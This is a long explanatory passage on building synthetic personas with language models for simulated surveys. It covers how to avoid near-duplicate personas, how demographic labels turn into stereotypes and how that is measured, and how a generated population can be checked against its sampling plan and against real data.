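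Xiao and colleagues deliberately included unusual people, and most of their models are small or medium-sized, so the figures may not apply to the best systems. Even so, their results show a limit to what a better list of attributes can achieve. Extra attributes make the profiles different, but those differences can still be lost or exaggerated in the personas' answers. For personality, exact scores may be safer than labels such as "high", though this experiment didn't compare the two.

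### Writing people in sequence

A program can also show the model the people it has already written, so that it can avoid repetition, such as a third retired teacher. In Yang and Zhang's tests, a model similarly came closer to a target percentage when it gave several answers in one call.

The amount of text the model has to read rises quickly if every call includes all the earlier profiles in full. With 500-word profiles, a set of 20 requires reading 190 earlier profiles in total, or 95,000 words, and a set of 1,000 requires about 250 million words. Using one-line summaries instead, such as "Maria, 52, bus driver, divorced, two sons", reduces the reading by a factor of about 70. The calls still have to run one after another, which is slow.

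Often the prompt needs to include only the people from the same combination, since only they have identical instructions. A single call could ask for all five urban non-graduates. A larger batch of 50 personas could come back short, or with thinner profiles towards the end. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem when they sent DeepSeek-V3 all 120 questionnaire items at once. It returned only about 50 answers, and they had to split the items into groups of 20.

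One compromise is to have the model briefly outline every person in one call, then expand each outline in a separate call. The planner can read 20 outlines in a minute and see whether half of them are teachers. This controls the main facts but not the style, so a detail such as the kitchen floor could still appear in several life stories.

Writing personas in sequence makes each one depend on the earlier ones, and the order can matter. If the first person is an ordinary bus driver and every later one has to be different, the last may be a lighthouse keeper who breeds falcons. This is useful for a stress test, but it gives a survey too many eccentric people and too few typical ones.

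### Rejecting near-duplicates

A program can compare each new persona with the accepted ones and request another if it is too similar, rather than relying on the model to avoid repetition. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that generates 50 participants for a simulated study, including a 63-year-old tatami craftsman who left school at fifteen. The system checks that each profile fits the requested demographics and isn't redundant with the rest of the pool, then saves the pool so that later runs use the same participants.

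Doan and colleagues used a separate model to judge every profile on its coherence, plausibility and realism, and kept about 95% of them. Checking profiles one at a time can catch an impossible job, but it can't detect that two profiles describe the same person.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared several ways to prevent repeated names. Their most effective method works as follows:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders instead of names.
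2. It proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability.
3. A program looks up how common each name is in the model's ordinary output and in the current run. It rejects any set containing a name with a share of 2% or more.
4. The program inserts the most probable remaining set and updates its count. If no set passes, it uses the one with the least common names.

The method cut the collision rate from 7.3% to 0.4% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens (the units of text that models process). Most of the gain came from asking for several options with probabilities, which reduced the rate by 89% even without a penalty for common names. When only first names were compared, so that Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne match, the full method's rate was 1.0%. The count for the current run takes effect only after 50 characters have been generated, so a set of 20 personas would need a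 lower threshold. *Synonymix* tried asking for options with probabilities on life stories, but the repeated images remained.

Simpler instructions worked less well. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no clear benefit, and repetition increased in 13 of the 20 models. Banning each model's 20 most common names reduced collisions, but other names became common instead, such as Hemlock for one Gemma model. The names also became less realistic, as the share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%, compared with 44% for the method that rejects repeated names. A persona prompt that bans teachers and gardeners could have a similar effect on occupations and hobbies.

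Whole profiles are harder to compare than names. A common approach converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates a similarity score for each pair, where 1 means the same meaning. The cut-off for treating two profiles as duplicates is hard to choose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8 simply because they answered the same question. If personas behaved the same way, a cut-off of 0.8 would flag 38 to 61 of the 190 pairs in a set of 20, even if all 20 people were quite different. A planner can choose a better cut-off by reading some pairs and noting the scores of those that seem to describe the same person.

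Replacing each rejected persona with another from the same entry preserves the planned totals, but the unplanned attributes can drift from their real shares because real people often resemble each other. If 90% of a group own a car, a filter that rejects similar personas will leave too many people without one. It is safer to apply the filter to details with thousands of possible values, such as names and life stories, and to draw common attributes such as car ownership from data before expansion.

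## How demographic labels become stereotypes

An entry such as "65 or over, rural, no degree" lists a person's demographic groups, but not how much those groups affect the person's opinions. Suppose 60% of a region's rural pensioners dislike online banking. If the model gives every rural pensioner the typical opinion, the synthetic population will have the right number of them, but all of them will dislike online banking instead of 60%.

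### Three faults in a group's answers

In an invented example, four urban and four rural adults rate their trust in the regional government from 1 to 7. The table compares their answers with those from three faulty simulations. Variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean, and in each row it is the same for both groups.

| Set of answers | Urban | Rural | Means | Variance within each group | Variation explained by place |
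|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.5 and 3.5 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Wrong averages | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1.25 | 17% |
| Exaggerated difference | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.5 and 2.5 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Members too alike | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4.5 and 3.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

If both averages are a point too high, the gap between town and country is still correct. If the difference is exaggerated, the gap is three points instead of one, but the average of all eight people is still 4. If the members of each group are too alike, every average is right, but the resident with very low trust and the one with very high trust are missing.

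The last column is a measure called eta-squared:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

For the real people, η² is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.25), or 17%. It rises when groups move apart and also when their members become more alike, so a high value doesn't show which has happened. The two often happen together. If every urban persona answers 5 and every rural one answers 3, η² is 100%.

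### Marked Personas

Early research looked at how models describe people. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, borrowed the idea of markedness from linguistics. A marked category is one that speakers tend to mention, while the unmarked one goes without saying. American writers often mention a person's race only if the person isn't White, for example. The method finds the words that set a marked group apart:

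1. Ask a model for self-descriptions, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The researchers generated 2,700 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender.
2. Choose an unmarked default for each attribute. They chose White and man.
3. For each word, divide its odds of appearing in the group's personas by its odds of appearing in the default personas, and take the logarithm.
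4. Divide the result by its standard error to get a z-score, and keep words that score above 1.96.
5. For a combined group such as Asian women, keep only the words that pass against both White personas and male personas.

If "petite" appears 20 times in 10,000 words of one group's personas and twice in 10,000 words of the default ones, the odds ratio is about 10, and its natural logarithm is 2.3. The standard error is roughly √(1/20 + 1/2) = 0.74, which gives a z-score of 3.1, high enough for the word to count as distinguishing the group. The actual method also adjusts for how common each word is in the other personas.

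Many of the words for White personas described colouring, such as "blue", "blonde" and "fair". The words for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", those for Black women "strength" and "resilience", and those for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". The words for nonbinary personas were largely about gender. None of the top words was negative, so a filter for insulting language would have missed the pattern. Even after the researchers removed explicit references to race and gender, a simple classifier could identify the group behind a GPT-4 persona 96% of the time.

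Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky compared the models' personas with self-descriptions that Black and White Americans had written for an earlier study in response to the same request. The models' personas contained more words from published lists of stereotypes. But these lists are an imperfect measure of stereotyping. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, partly because that list includes "tall" and "athletic".

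Marked Personas avoids fixed lists of stereotypes, but someone still has to judge whether the words it finds are stereotypes. Blue eyes are more common among White people, and a z-score can't distinguish a fact like this from a cliché about resilience.

### CoMPosT

A self-description gives a model little to write about except identity. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) tested whether models also focus on identity when a persona is given another topic. When asked for online comments about computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about the topic as "a person" but about identity as "a nonbinary person".

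The method makes two measurements on a set of texts, with 100 texts collected for each of three requests: the persona commenting on the topic, an unspecified person commenting on the same topic, and the persona commenting with no topic specified.

1. Individuation is how easily a program can tell the persona's comments from the unspecified person's. A classifier learns from 80% of the texts, and its accuracy on the rest is the score. An accuracy of 50% is chance, and if the program can't do better, the comments aren't a caricature.
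2. Exaggeration is how far the persona's comments have moved from the topic towards the persona's identity. The program finds the words that distinguish the persona's topic-free texts from the unspecified person's comments. From the meanings of these words it constructs a scale that runs from topic to identity, and it gives each set of texts an average position s.

exaggeration = (s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)) / (s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic))

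If the persona's comments on the topic are at position 0.4, anybody else's are at 0.1 and the topic-free texts are at 0.5, exaggeration is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the persona's comments are as relevant as anybody else's, and a score of 1 means that they read as if there had been no topic.

The researchers tested 15 personas in simulated online forums and interviews. The program could distinguish each one from an unspecified person. Nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had some of the highest exaggeration scores in both settings. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so a planner can reduce caricature somewhat by asking narrower questions.

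A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The simulated women's comments scored low, even though one of the topic-free texts was an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner. The method also uses no human comments, so it can't show how often real nonbinary people would mention their identity when discussing computers.

### Comparing models with members of a group

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from four 2023 models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B). The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The models answered from the perspective of each identity. The researchers collected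 100 answers per question from each source.

They then used six measures of distance to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to outsiders' imitations. The table shows in how many comparisons the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

| Identity | What life is like for the group (of 24) | Two political questions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
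| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 | 32 |

GPT-4, prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it couldn't see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might well expect someone with impaired vision to answer this way. This kind of stereotyping didn't appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

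The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When the researchers rated each answer on a five-point scale, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the points in 100 answers. When describing life as a nonbinary person, models repeatedly said how hard it is to have your pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call this narrowing "flattening", which is unrelated to flattening a sampling plan into a list.

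The human answers came from 100 different people, whereas each model received the same short prompt 100 times. Full personas would give a model more information, but most of the models that Xiao and colleagues tested still gave overly similar answers to varied profiles.

#### Causes and suggested remedies

The researchers plausibly trace the imitation effect to training text, which rarely identifies its author's group. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may have written it. Their explanation for the lack of variety is weaker. They attribute it to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text, but a model does best on this objective by giving every possible continuation its true probability, including the unusual ones. Later training seems a more likely cause, as in Gu and colleagues' test with random digits.

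The study tested three remedies:

- Names: replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. It helped less with White personas.
- Temperature: raising this setting, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased variety only a little. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words as people did, but its text was no longer coherent.
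- Other attributes: when the aim was a wide range of ideas, demographic labels weren't necessary. Short personas with details such as a favourite meal gave the widest range in three of the four models.

The last result matters for coverage plans because a developer looking for unusual reactions to an app can vary habits and opinions without prompting the model to answer as a member of an ethnic group.

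### Evidence from newer models

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models the demographics of real survey respondents and asked them the questions those respondents had answered. The respondents were Americans in the General Social Survey and people from 63 countries in the World Values Survey. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama 3.

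Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the attitudes that models simulated. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the real variation and explained up to about 67% of the simulated variation.

These are extreme cases. Across the American questions and groups, the median excess was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Part of the excess could be due to sample size, because the human figures come from the full survey and the simulated ones from about 100 respondents per question. Splitting 100 people into seven groups at random would "explain" about 6% of the variation on average, which is too little to account for a jump from 1.5% to 67%.

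Larger models did no better. With single answers to the American questions, the median excess was 5 points for Llama 70B and 3 for Llama 8B.

Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each possible answer instead of a single answer. With Sonnet 4.6, this reduced the distance between the simulated and real overall distributions of American answers from 0.082 to 0.017, where 0 is a perfect match. But the median excess rose from 8 points to 10. A simulated population can therefore come very close to the national result while its groups remain stereotyped. A company that used the models to find the segment with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong segment in at least half of the cases.

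η² combines two faults, so it helps to look at the spread of answers separately. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that, on the SocSci experiments, the answers of the model Socrates-DPO typically had 0.49 times the standard deviation of human answers, or about a quarter of the variance. For 28 outcomes, the model gave the same answer for every participant.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found an even narrower spread in Llama 3.3 70B. In 88% of cases, the model put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer. It was good at identifying the majority opinion, but random answers came closer than the model's to the full human distribution.

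A simulation can have one fault without the others. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents correctly predicted the direction of group differences on three of four attributes, and their average answers to 22 questions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real ones. Some averages were still well off. For example, the simulated respondents walked a few times a week, while the real ones walked a few times a month. The simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than real people did. Such a population could help a researcher choose questions that divide the public, but not estimate how many people hold a minority view.

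### Personas written by people

Human writers use stereotypes too, so model-written personas need a human comparison. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-generated personas with ten written by human-computer interaction specialists who had little experience writing personas. Participants could tell them apart and found the AI personas clearer, more consistent and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. A team that chooses personas for their clarity may therefore end up with the more stereotyped set.

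*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with people's own responses. The models overemphasized race and used more culturally coded language than people did. As in *Marked Personas*, a positive tone often hid the problem. Shomir Wilson, one of the researchers, told Penn State that developers should check personas with the communities they are meant to represent.

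Stereotypes can also affect which demographic group a model assigns to a persona with a given trait. When psychoticism was set to its maximum, several of the models tested by Amidei and colleagues generated too many nonbinary and LGBTQ+ personas.

### Removing identity details

If labels cause caricature, a planner could hide or remove some of them. Lutz and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting 15 combinations of race and gender to five open models. A prompt could state the identity directly ("a Hispanic woman"), list it by category or imply it with a name ("Ms. Garcia"). It could also give the details as answers in a short interview.

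Names and the interview format reduced the number of words in self-descriptions that set a group apart. They also nearly eliminated cases where models answered English prompts in another language when the persona was Hispanic.

On survey questions, however, explicit labels in an interview format brought OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to real opinion, nearer to the human answers than names did. The average distance was 0.12 for those labels and 0.14 for names in every format. Names probably reduce stereotyping partly because they give the model less information, which is a disadvantage when the group's opinions do differ. Some models also misinterpreted the names, taking surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one persona became a history enthusiast from Paris.

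Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, removed political details from personas instead of demographic ones. They simulated a social network with 500 personas based on answers to an American election survey. The personas formed almost no ties across party lines, even though their feeds favoured posts from the other party. They then removed three kinds of statement, one after another: lists of people and institutions the persona loved or hated, the persona's party, and its 2020 vote. They kept the statement of whether the persona was liberal or conservative.

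Removing these details from the model's instructions significantly increased ties between Democrats and Republicans, while removing them from the public biographies made no significant difference. The original instructions may have exaggerated people's feelings, because they restated a rating above 90 out of 100 as "You love" that person or institution. The experiment used only GPT-4o-mini, so other models might react less strongly to such wording.

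#### Real differences between groups

Michailidis and Santos measured segregation with an index:

E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties

The index is −1 when nobody has a tie to the other party and 0 when half of all ties cross party lines. The paper cites research in which 20% to 33% of the accounts that partisans followed on Twitter belonged to the other side, which gives an index between −0.60 and −0.34. The full personas were too segregated, but a network with an index of 0 would also be wrong.

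In the trust in government example, too, giving urban and rural personas the same average would remove a real difference of one point along with the stereotype, and a study of rural discontent would find nothing. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang also want simulations to keep the differences that matter.

Whether groups should differ in the results depends on the task. Lutz and colleagues argue that race and gender alone shouldn't determine how people describe themselves, but that survey answers should differ between groups as much as real opinions do. A survey planner without data on how much real opinions differ can't tell a stereotype from an accurate difference, and removing the label doesn't solve that problem.

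### Adding more about each person

Demographics leave much of a person's opinion unexplained. In the American data that Chen and colleagues used, a statistical model trained on real answers correctly predicted only 62% of respondents' answers from their demographics. The language models predicted at most 59%. Adding facts about the individual should in principle help.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, tested this with life events from a long-running British survey. They simulated 100 respondents with three small models. They measured variation within groups as the average distance between two members' answers. The table shows the gap between the simulated and human averages, and a smaller gap is better.

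| Information or instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Instruction to avoid stereotypes | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Random life events | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Relevant events from the person's life | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| LifeMem, the researchers' method | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

LifeMem finds five relevant events for each question and trains a small add-on to the model for each person, using that person's history. It came closest to human variety with all three models, though a large gap remained. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes gave worse results than a plain profile with two of the three models.

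Random events produced between 35% and 46% of LifeMem's improvement over the profile. So some of the added variety comes just from giving each persona different text, and it needn't resemble the differences between real people. LifeMem also needs years of records about each person, which a sampling plan doesn't provide.

Interviews are another source of detail. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which simulated people were more faithful to the real people they represented when they were based on interviews. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) finds that simulations of particular people are easier to defend when the prompt contains plenty of information relevant to what the researcher is measuring.

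A long profile can have surprisingly little effect, so the relevance of its details may matter more than its length. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared simulations based on full profiles of real people with simulations based only on their demographics. The full-profile simulations were only slightly more accurate, and their answers were closer to those of the demographics-only simulations than to the people's own. The demographic labels therefore seem to have shaped the answers much more than the rest of the profile did.

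An added attribute can also become a stereotype. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o vote as respondents to a 2020 election survey. Republicans received 41% of the real respondents' two-party vote. The simulated share was 30% with demographics alone and fell to 10% when information about the candidates was added. Adding each respondent's ideology raised it to 47%, much closer to the real result. But ideology predicted votes more strongly in the simulations than in reality, so they had too few conservatives who voted for Democrats and too few liberals who voted for Republicans.

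## Checking a generated population against its plan and its target

When a simulated survey gives a wrong result, the cause may be a wrong share in the plan, a person missing from the list, a model that generated too few conservatives, or stereotyped answers. Any of these can produce the same final figure, so a planner has to compare each step's output with its input to find the cause. Agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, raise a similar problem. Iowa State University's *Empirical Validation and Verification* describes four aspects of checking such models, including whether the inputs are empirically meaningful and whether the simulated processes resemble real ones.

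### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Steps that could be at fault | Outside data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and target population | Dimensions, shares, rounding | Census or survey figures |
| List and plan | Flattening, or using only part of the list | None |
| Finished personas and list | Expansion | Figures for unplanned attributes |
| Simulated answers and human answers | Any step, including the answering itself | Human answers to the same questions |

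It is best to compare the plan with the target population both before and after rounding. If the unrounded shares match the target but the rounded counts don't, rounding caused the error. A tally of the persona list should match the plan exactly. If even one person is missing, the code has a bug or somebody used only part of the list.

Code can check the age, education and place in each finished profile against the persona's entry in the plan. The plan doesn't specify some attributes, such as politics and income, so the planner has to compare their shares among the personas with those in the target population.

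A comparison with human answers, such as the alignment score of Li and colleagues, tests the whole process at once. Giving the same personas to several models helps separate the answering step from the rest. *MatrAIx*, which presents a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, reports a test in which about 1,000 personas chose a subscription to Notion, a note-taking program. With Claude Opus 4.8, 23% chose a paid plan, compared with 76% with GPT 5.5 and 94% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The personas were the same each time, so neither the sampling plan nor the expansion can explain the gap.

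A good result in one comparison is no evidence about the others, partly because errors can cancel out. Suppose 25% of the region's people over 65 and 50% of everybody else support a new bus lane, which makes 45% overall. A set of 20 with eight older people instead of four would also give 45% if three of the eight and six of the other 12 supported it. The set would have too many older people, and their support would be too high, at 37.5% instead of 25%. An average can also be right when the members of each group are too alike, which only a measure of variation within groups would show.

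In a controlled study in *MatrAIx*, personas run on Opus 4.8 followed their assigned style, for example by using or avoiding jargon, in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%). But when personas reported their age band in a larger run, the answer matched the profile only 16.9% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 16.3% with GPT 5.5, about the same as guessing (16.7%). Haiku 4.5 was right for all 1,000 personas. Results so close to chance suggest that the ages never reached Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, or that the analysis paired answers with the wrong profiles, and a high style score can't reveal either fault.

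### Distance and coverage

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far one set of shares is from another:

TVD = ½ × sum over all categories of |share in the set − target share|

The total variation distance between two sets of category shares is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0% when the shares are identical and 100% when the two sets have no category in common. It is also the smallest share of people in one set who would have to change category to make the sets match.

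Suppose a planner multiplies the region's marginals, gets 1.6 older graduates, and rounds up to two. The targets below come from the table fitted earlier to a survey of 100 people.

| Combination | Target | Set of 20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, degree | 4.6% | 10% (2 people) | 5.4 points |
| 65 or over, no degree | 15.4% | 10% (2 people) | 5.4 points |
| Under 65, degree | 35.4% | 30% (6 people) | 5.4 points |
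| Under 65, no degree | 44.6% | 50% (10 people) | 5.4 points |

The set has four older people and eight graduates, as it should, so the distance is zero for both age and education. For the two attributes together, it is ½ × 21.6 = 10.8%. Changing two people would reduce this to 0.8%, the lowest possible with 20 people. With ten attributes there are 45 pairs, and the planner should report the largest distance as well as the average, because one badly wrong pair barely changes the average.

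Distance says little about missing people, so the planner also needs a measure of coverage:

coverage = required combinations with at least one persona / all required combinations

The largest-remainder plan for the region fills 10 of the 12 combinations, a coverage of 83%. If the attributes are independent, its distance from the target shares across all 12 combinations is only 7.4%, because the two missing groups of rural graduates make up 4% of adults. A set with one persona for every combination has a coverage of 100% and a distance of 32% before weighting. The planner should list the required combinations, excluding impossible ones, before looking at the results.

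### What 20 or 30 personas can show

A random sample of real people also differs from its population. If a sample has N people, its average distance from the true shares p is roughly

½ × sum over all categories of √(2p(1 − p) / (πN))

For the four combinations in the table, this distance is about 14% with 20 people and 11% with 30. The faulty set, at 10.8%, is therefore closer to the target than a typical random sample of 20 real adults. With so few people, the distance alone can't show whether a sampling method is sound.

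The planner can test the method on a larger scale before a language model writes any personas. If code draws 2,000 entries, the average distance due to chance falls to about 1.4%. Multiplying the marginals would still produce a distance of about 6.8%, so the error would stand out.

Answers from small sets are just as uncertain. If 14 of 20 personas like a product, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 85%. If 21 of 30 do, it is 52% to 83%. For one *MatrAIx* task, 24 personas browsed the real Apple News app on a simulated iPhone and decided whether to subscribe. One subscribed with GPT 5.5 (95% interval 1% to 20%), five with Opus 4.8 (9% to 41%) and none with Haiku 4.5 (0% to 14%).

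These intervals cover only random sampling error, not bias in the model. Even with about 1,000 personas per model, the Notion results differed widely.

The small News test was more useful for finding reasons than for estimating a subscription rate. With each model, 23 of the 24 explanations mentioned something specific to the persona, such as the lack of Portuguese-language news or electrical engineering magazines.

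### What TinyTroupe's scores test

TinyTroupe has two tools for checking personas. A validator questions a persona and scores how closely its answers match the user's expectations. A proposition is a claim in ordinary language, for example, that a persona's next action fits its profile. A language model judges whether the claim is true or scores it from 0 to 9.

The library can also use propositions to correct behaviour during a simulation. In an example from Salem and colleagues, a persona named Sophia Patel, who has children, was about to say yes to the adult-oriented holiday. The judge scored this action 6 out of 9 because it conflicted with her family-oriented beliefs. The program then discarded the action and requested a better one.

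A copy of the scoring code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, defines the scale. A score of 0 means the claim is completely false, 1 to 3 mostly false, 4 or 5 mixed, 6 to 8 mostly true, and 9 completely true. The instructions tell the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, but to give a 9 if the data needed to judge the claim is missing. A user could therefore enter the claim "these 20 personas represent the region's adults", supply no census figures, and get a score of 9.

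The code also leaves the personas' profiles out of the judge's input unless the user asks for them. Without a profile, the judge has nothing to compare the behaviour with, so the rule about missing data again calls for a 9.

Even when the scores work as intended, they measure only whether each persona behaves like its profile, so four identical retired teachers could all score 9. The scores may also favour stereotypes, because the instructions call for a lower score when the judge can't easily trace behaviour back to the profile. A rural pensioner who loves online banking could lose points, although the region has many such people.

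#### The experiments

Salem and colleagues used the scores to test two features: action correction, which is the check that caught Sophia Patel's answer, and a variety intervention, which prompts personas to think of something new when their ideas start to repeat. The table gives each average without the features, then with them. The last column is a count of ideas, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

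| Experiment | Feature | Fits profile | Self-consistent | Fluent | Range of topics | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming, average customers | Both | 6.72 → 5.81 | 7.16 → 5.00 | 7.27 → 6.75 | 6.63 → 6.15 | 3.85 → 8.28 |
| Brainstorming, difficult customers | Both | 4.15 → 4.95 | 5.60 → 3.54 | 6.34 → 3.22 | 6.29 → 4.88 | 4.17 → 2.45 |
| Brainstorming, difficult customers | Variety | 5.34 → 4.74 | 5.47 → 4.55 | 6.45 → 6.11 (n.s.) | 5.88 → 6.42 (n.s.) | 3.96 → 9.29 |
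| Debates on controversial subjects | Correction | 6.16 → 6.63 | 5.81 → 6.79 | 6.48 → 6.38 (n.s.) | 5.04 → 4.92 (n.s.) | Not counted |

The variety intervention more than doubled the number of ideas when used alone, but the personas fitted their profiles less well. In the debates, correction made personas truer to their profiles and more consistent. With difficult customers, the two features together raised the profile-fit score by 0.80. However, the two groups of difficult customers without added features scored 4.15 and 5.34. If both groups had the same set-up, chance differences between runs can be larger than that improvement.

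None of these experiments compares the personas with real people. Salem and colleagues call language-model judging generally "fairly reliable", but GPT-4o-mini both played the personas and scored them, so the same errors about how customers behave may affect both the personas and their scores.

Human judges would avoid this circularity. In *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a human judge rated from 1 to 5 how well simulated users of surveys, chatbots and websites matched their profiles. The ratings were high, though lower for some tasks that called for professional knowledge. They don't show whether the personas were representative, because the researchers chose the 50 personas for each application by how closely their profiles matched its description, and left calibration against human data to future work.

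#### Comparisons with real data

Later versions of the library from Salem and colleagues add a profiler, which examines the distribution of attributes in a generated sample, and an empirical validator, which compares simulated results with real data. The validator's tests include the t-test, which compares averages, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A cumulative distribution gives the share of people at or below each value, such as the share who gave a rating of 3 or lower.

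These tools suit a request for a representative sample better, but a small set of personas can pass too easily. With 20 personas, the largest gap must exceed about 29 percentage points for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to be significant, even if the human sample is huge. With 30 personas, it must exceed about 24 points. A non-significant result may therefore just mean that there were too few personas to detect a difference.

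### What published studies report

*Whose Personae?*, a 2025 paper by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues for a conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES), reviews 63 papers that used synthetic personas. The team searched the proceedings of leading AI and language-technology conferences from January 2023 to April 2025 for "persona" in titles and abstracts, and kept full papers with experiments on at least one language model. Two of the researchers screened the papers independently, and two coded each one.

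The most common target was an undifferentiated "general population", used in 27 papers (43%). Users of particular platforms were the target in 25% of papers, fictional or simulated characters in 11%, people from a particular place in 8%, occupations in 8% and healthcare groups in 5%. About half of the papers mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. Among the rest, gender was the most common attribute (25 papers), followed by age (19), race or ethnicity (17), political views (16), education (14) and religion (12). Only five papers mentioned disability, and only five mentioned economic status.

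Of the 63 papers, only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative. Some of the others may not have needed to, since a study of film characters, for example, has no census to match. The reviewers also checked only the main text, so they may have missed discussions in appendices. A paper can discuss representativeness and still fall well short of it. The search term also probably missed many simulated surveys, which most need to be representative but are often described with the term "silicon sample" instead of "persona".

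Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six parts: application, population, data source, realism of the setting, reproducibility and generalisability. They recommend that researchers define the task and the demographic group, base attributes on real data where possible, discuss representativeness, and publish the complete set of personas with the code. They also recommend that researchers disclose their funding and explain how their own backgrounds might have influenced the design. None of the 63 papers explicitly discussed the influence of the researchers' backgrounds.

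The checklist would be a clear improvement, but a study could answer its representativeness question with marginal distributions alone. Many studies also omit more basic information. *Using AI for User Representation* reports that only 27 of 52 articles on AI-generated personas included their prompts. Of those 27, eight disclosed model settings and six used more than one model.

### The population requested and the population obtained

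Each *MatrAIx* run stores two descriptions of its personas. The first is the request, such as adults with varying levels of technical skill, in equal groups. The second records how the program handled that request, including the eligible records, the size of each group, the weights, the seed and the identifier of every persona selected. Failed trials stay on record, and the rules forbid silently replacing them after the results are known.

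These records exposed an error in a test of a meal-planning chatbot. The three models were supposed to play the same personas, but only 43 of 370 identifiers in the GPT 5.5 run matched the shared list. The researchers therefore didn't interpret the comparison between that run and the other two. If only the request had been recorded, the difference in personas would have looked like a difference between models.

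The project's public set of about a million personas has a similar audit. It combines 599,847 records based on real people, including many Wikipedia biographies and software developers, with 400,000 synthetic ones chosen to offset the imbalance. For each value of an attribute, the number of synthetic records needed is

needed = target share × (human records with a known value + 400,000) − human records with this value

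If 150,000 human records come from a region that should have 10% of the total, or 100,000 records, the formula calls for 100,000 − 150,000 = −50,000 synthetic records. Adding synthetic records cannot remove that surplus, so the target is impossible to meet. The audit lists such targets beside the shares achieved. It covers only the marginal distributions of age, region, gender and urban or rural residence, so a user who needs the right number of older rural women must check that separately.

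### A record to publish

The following record would let another researcher repeat the comparisons between the target, plan, list and finished personas. Its examples are for the invented region.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The exact wording and the population it refers to | Adults living in the region on 1 January 2026 |
| Dimensions | Every value and boundary, and who chose them | Age in three groups: under 35, 35 to 64, 65 or over |
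| Data sources | Table or survey, date, and any assumption of independence | Census totals; survey of 100 adults for age and education |
| Plan | Target share, expected number and final count for every combination, including zeros | Rural graduates over 65: 1.6%, 0.32, 0 |
| List | All entries with identifiers, and which ones became personas | P01 to P20, all used |
| Seeds | One for each random step, with the software version | Rounding: 101; shuffling: 102 |
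| Model | Name, version, date, settings and prompts for writing, answering and judging | One model for writing, another for answering |
| Finished personas | Full profiles and their answers | 20 profiles, 20 sets of answers |
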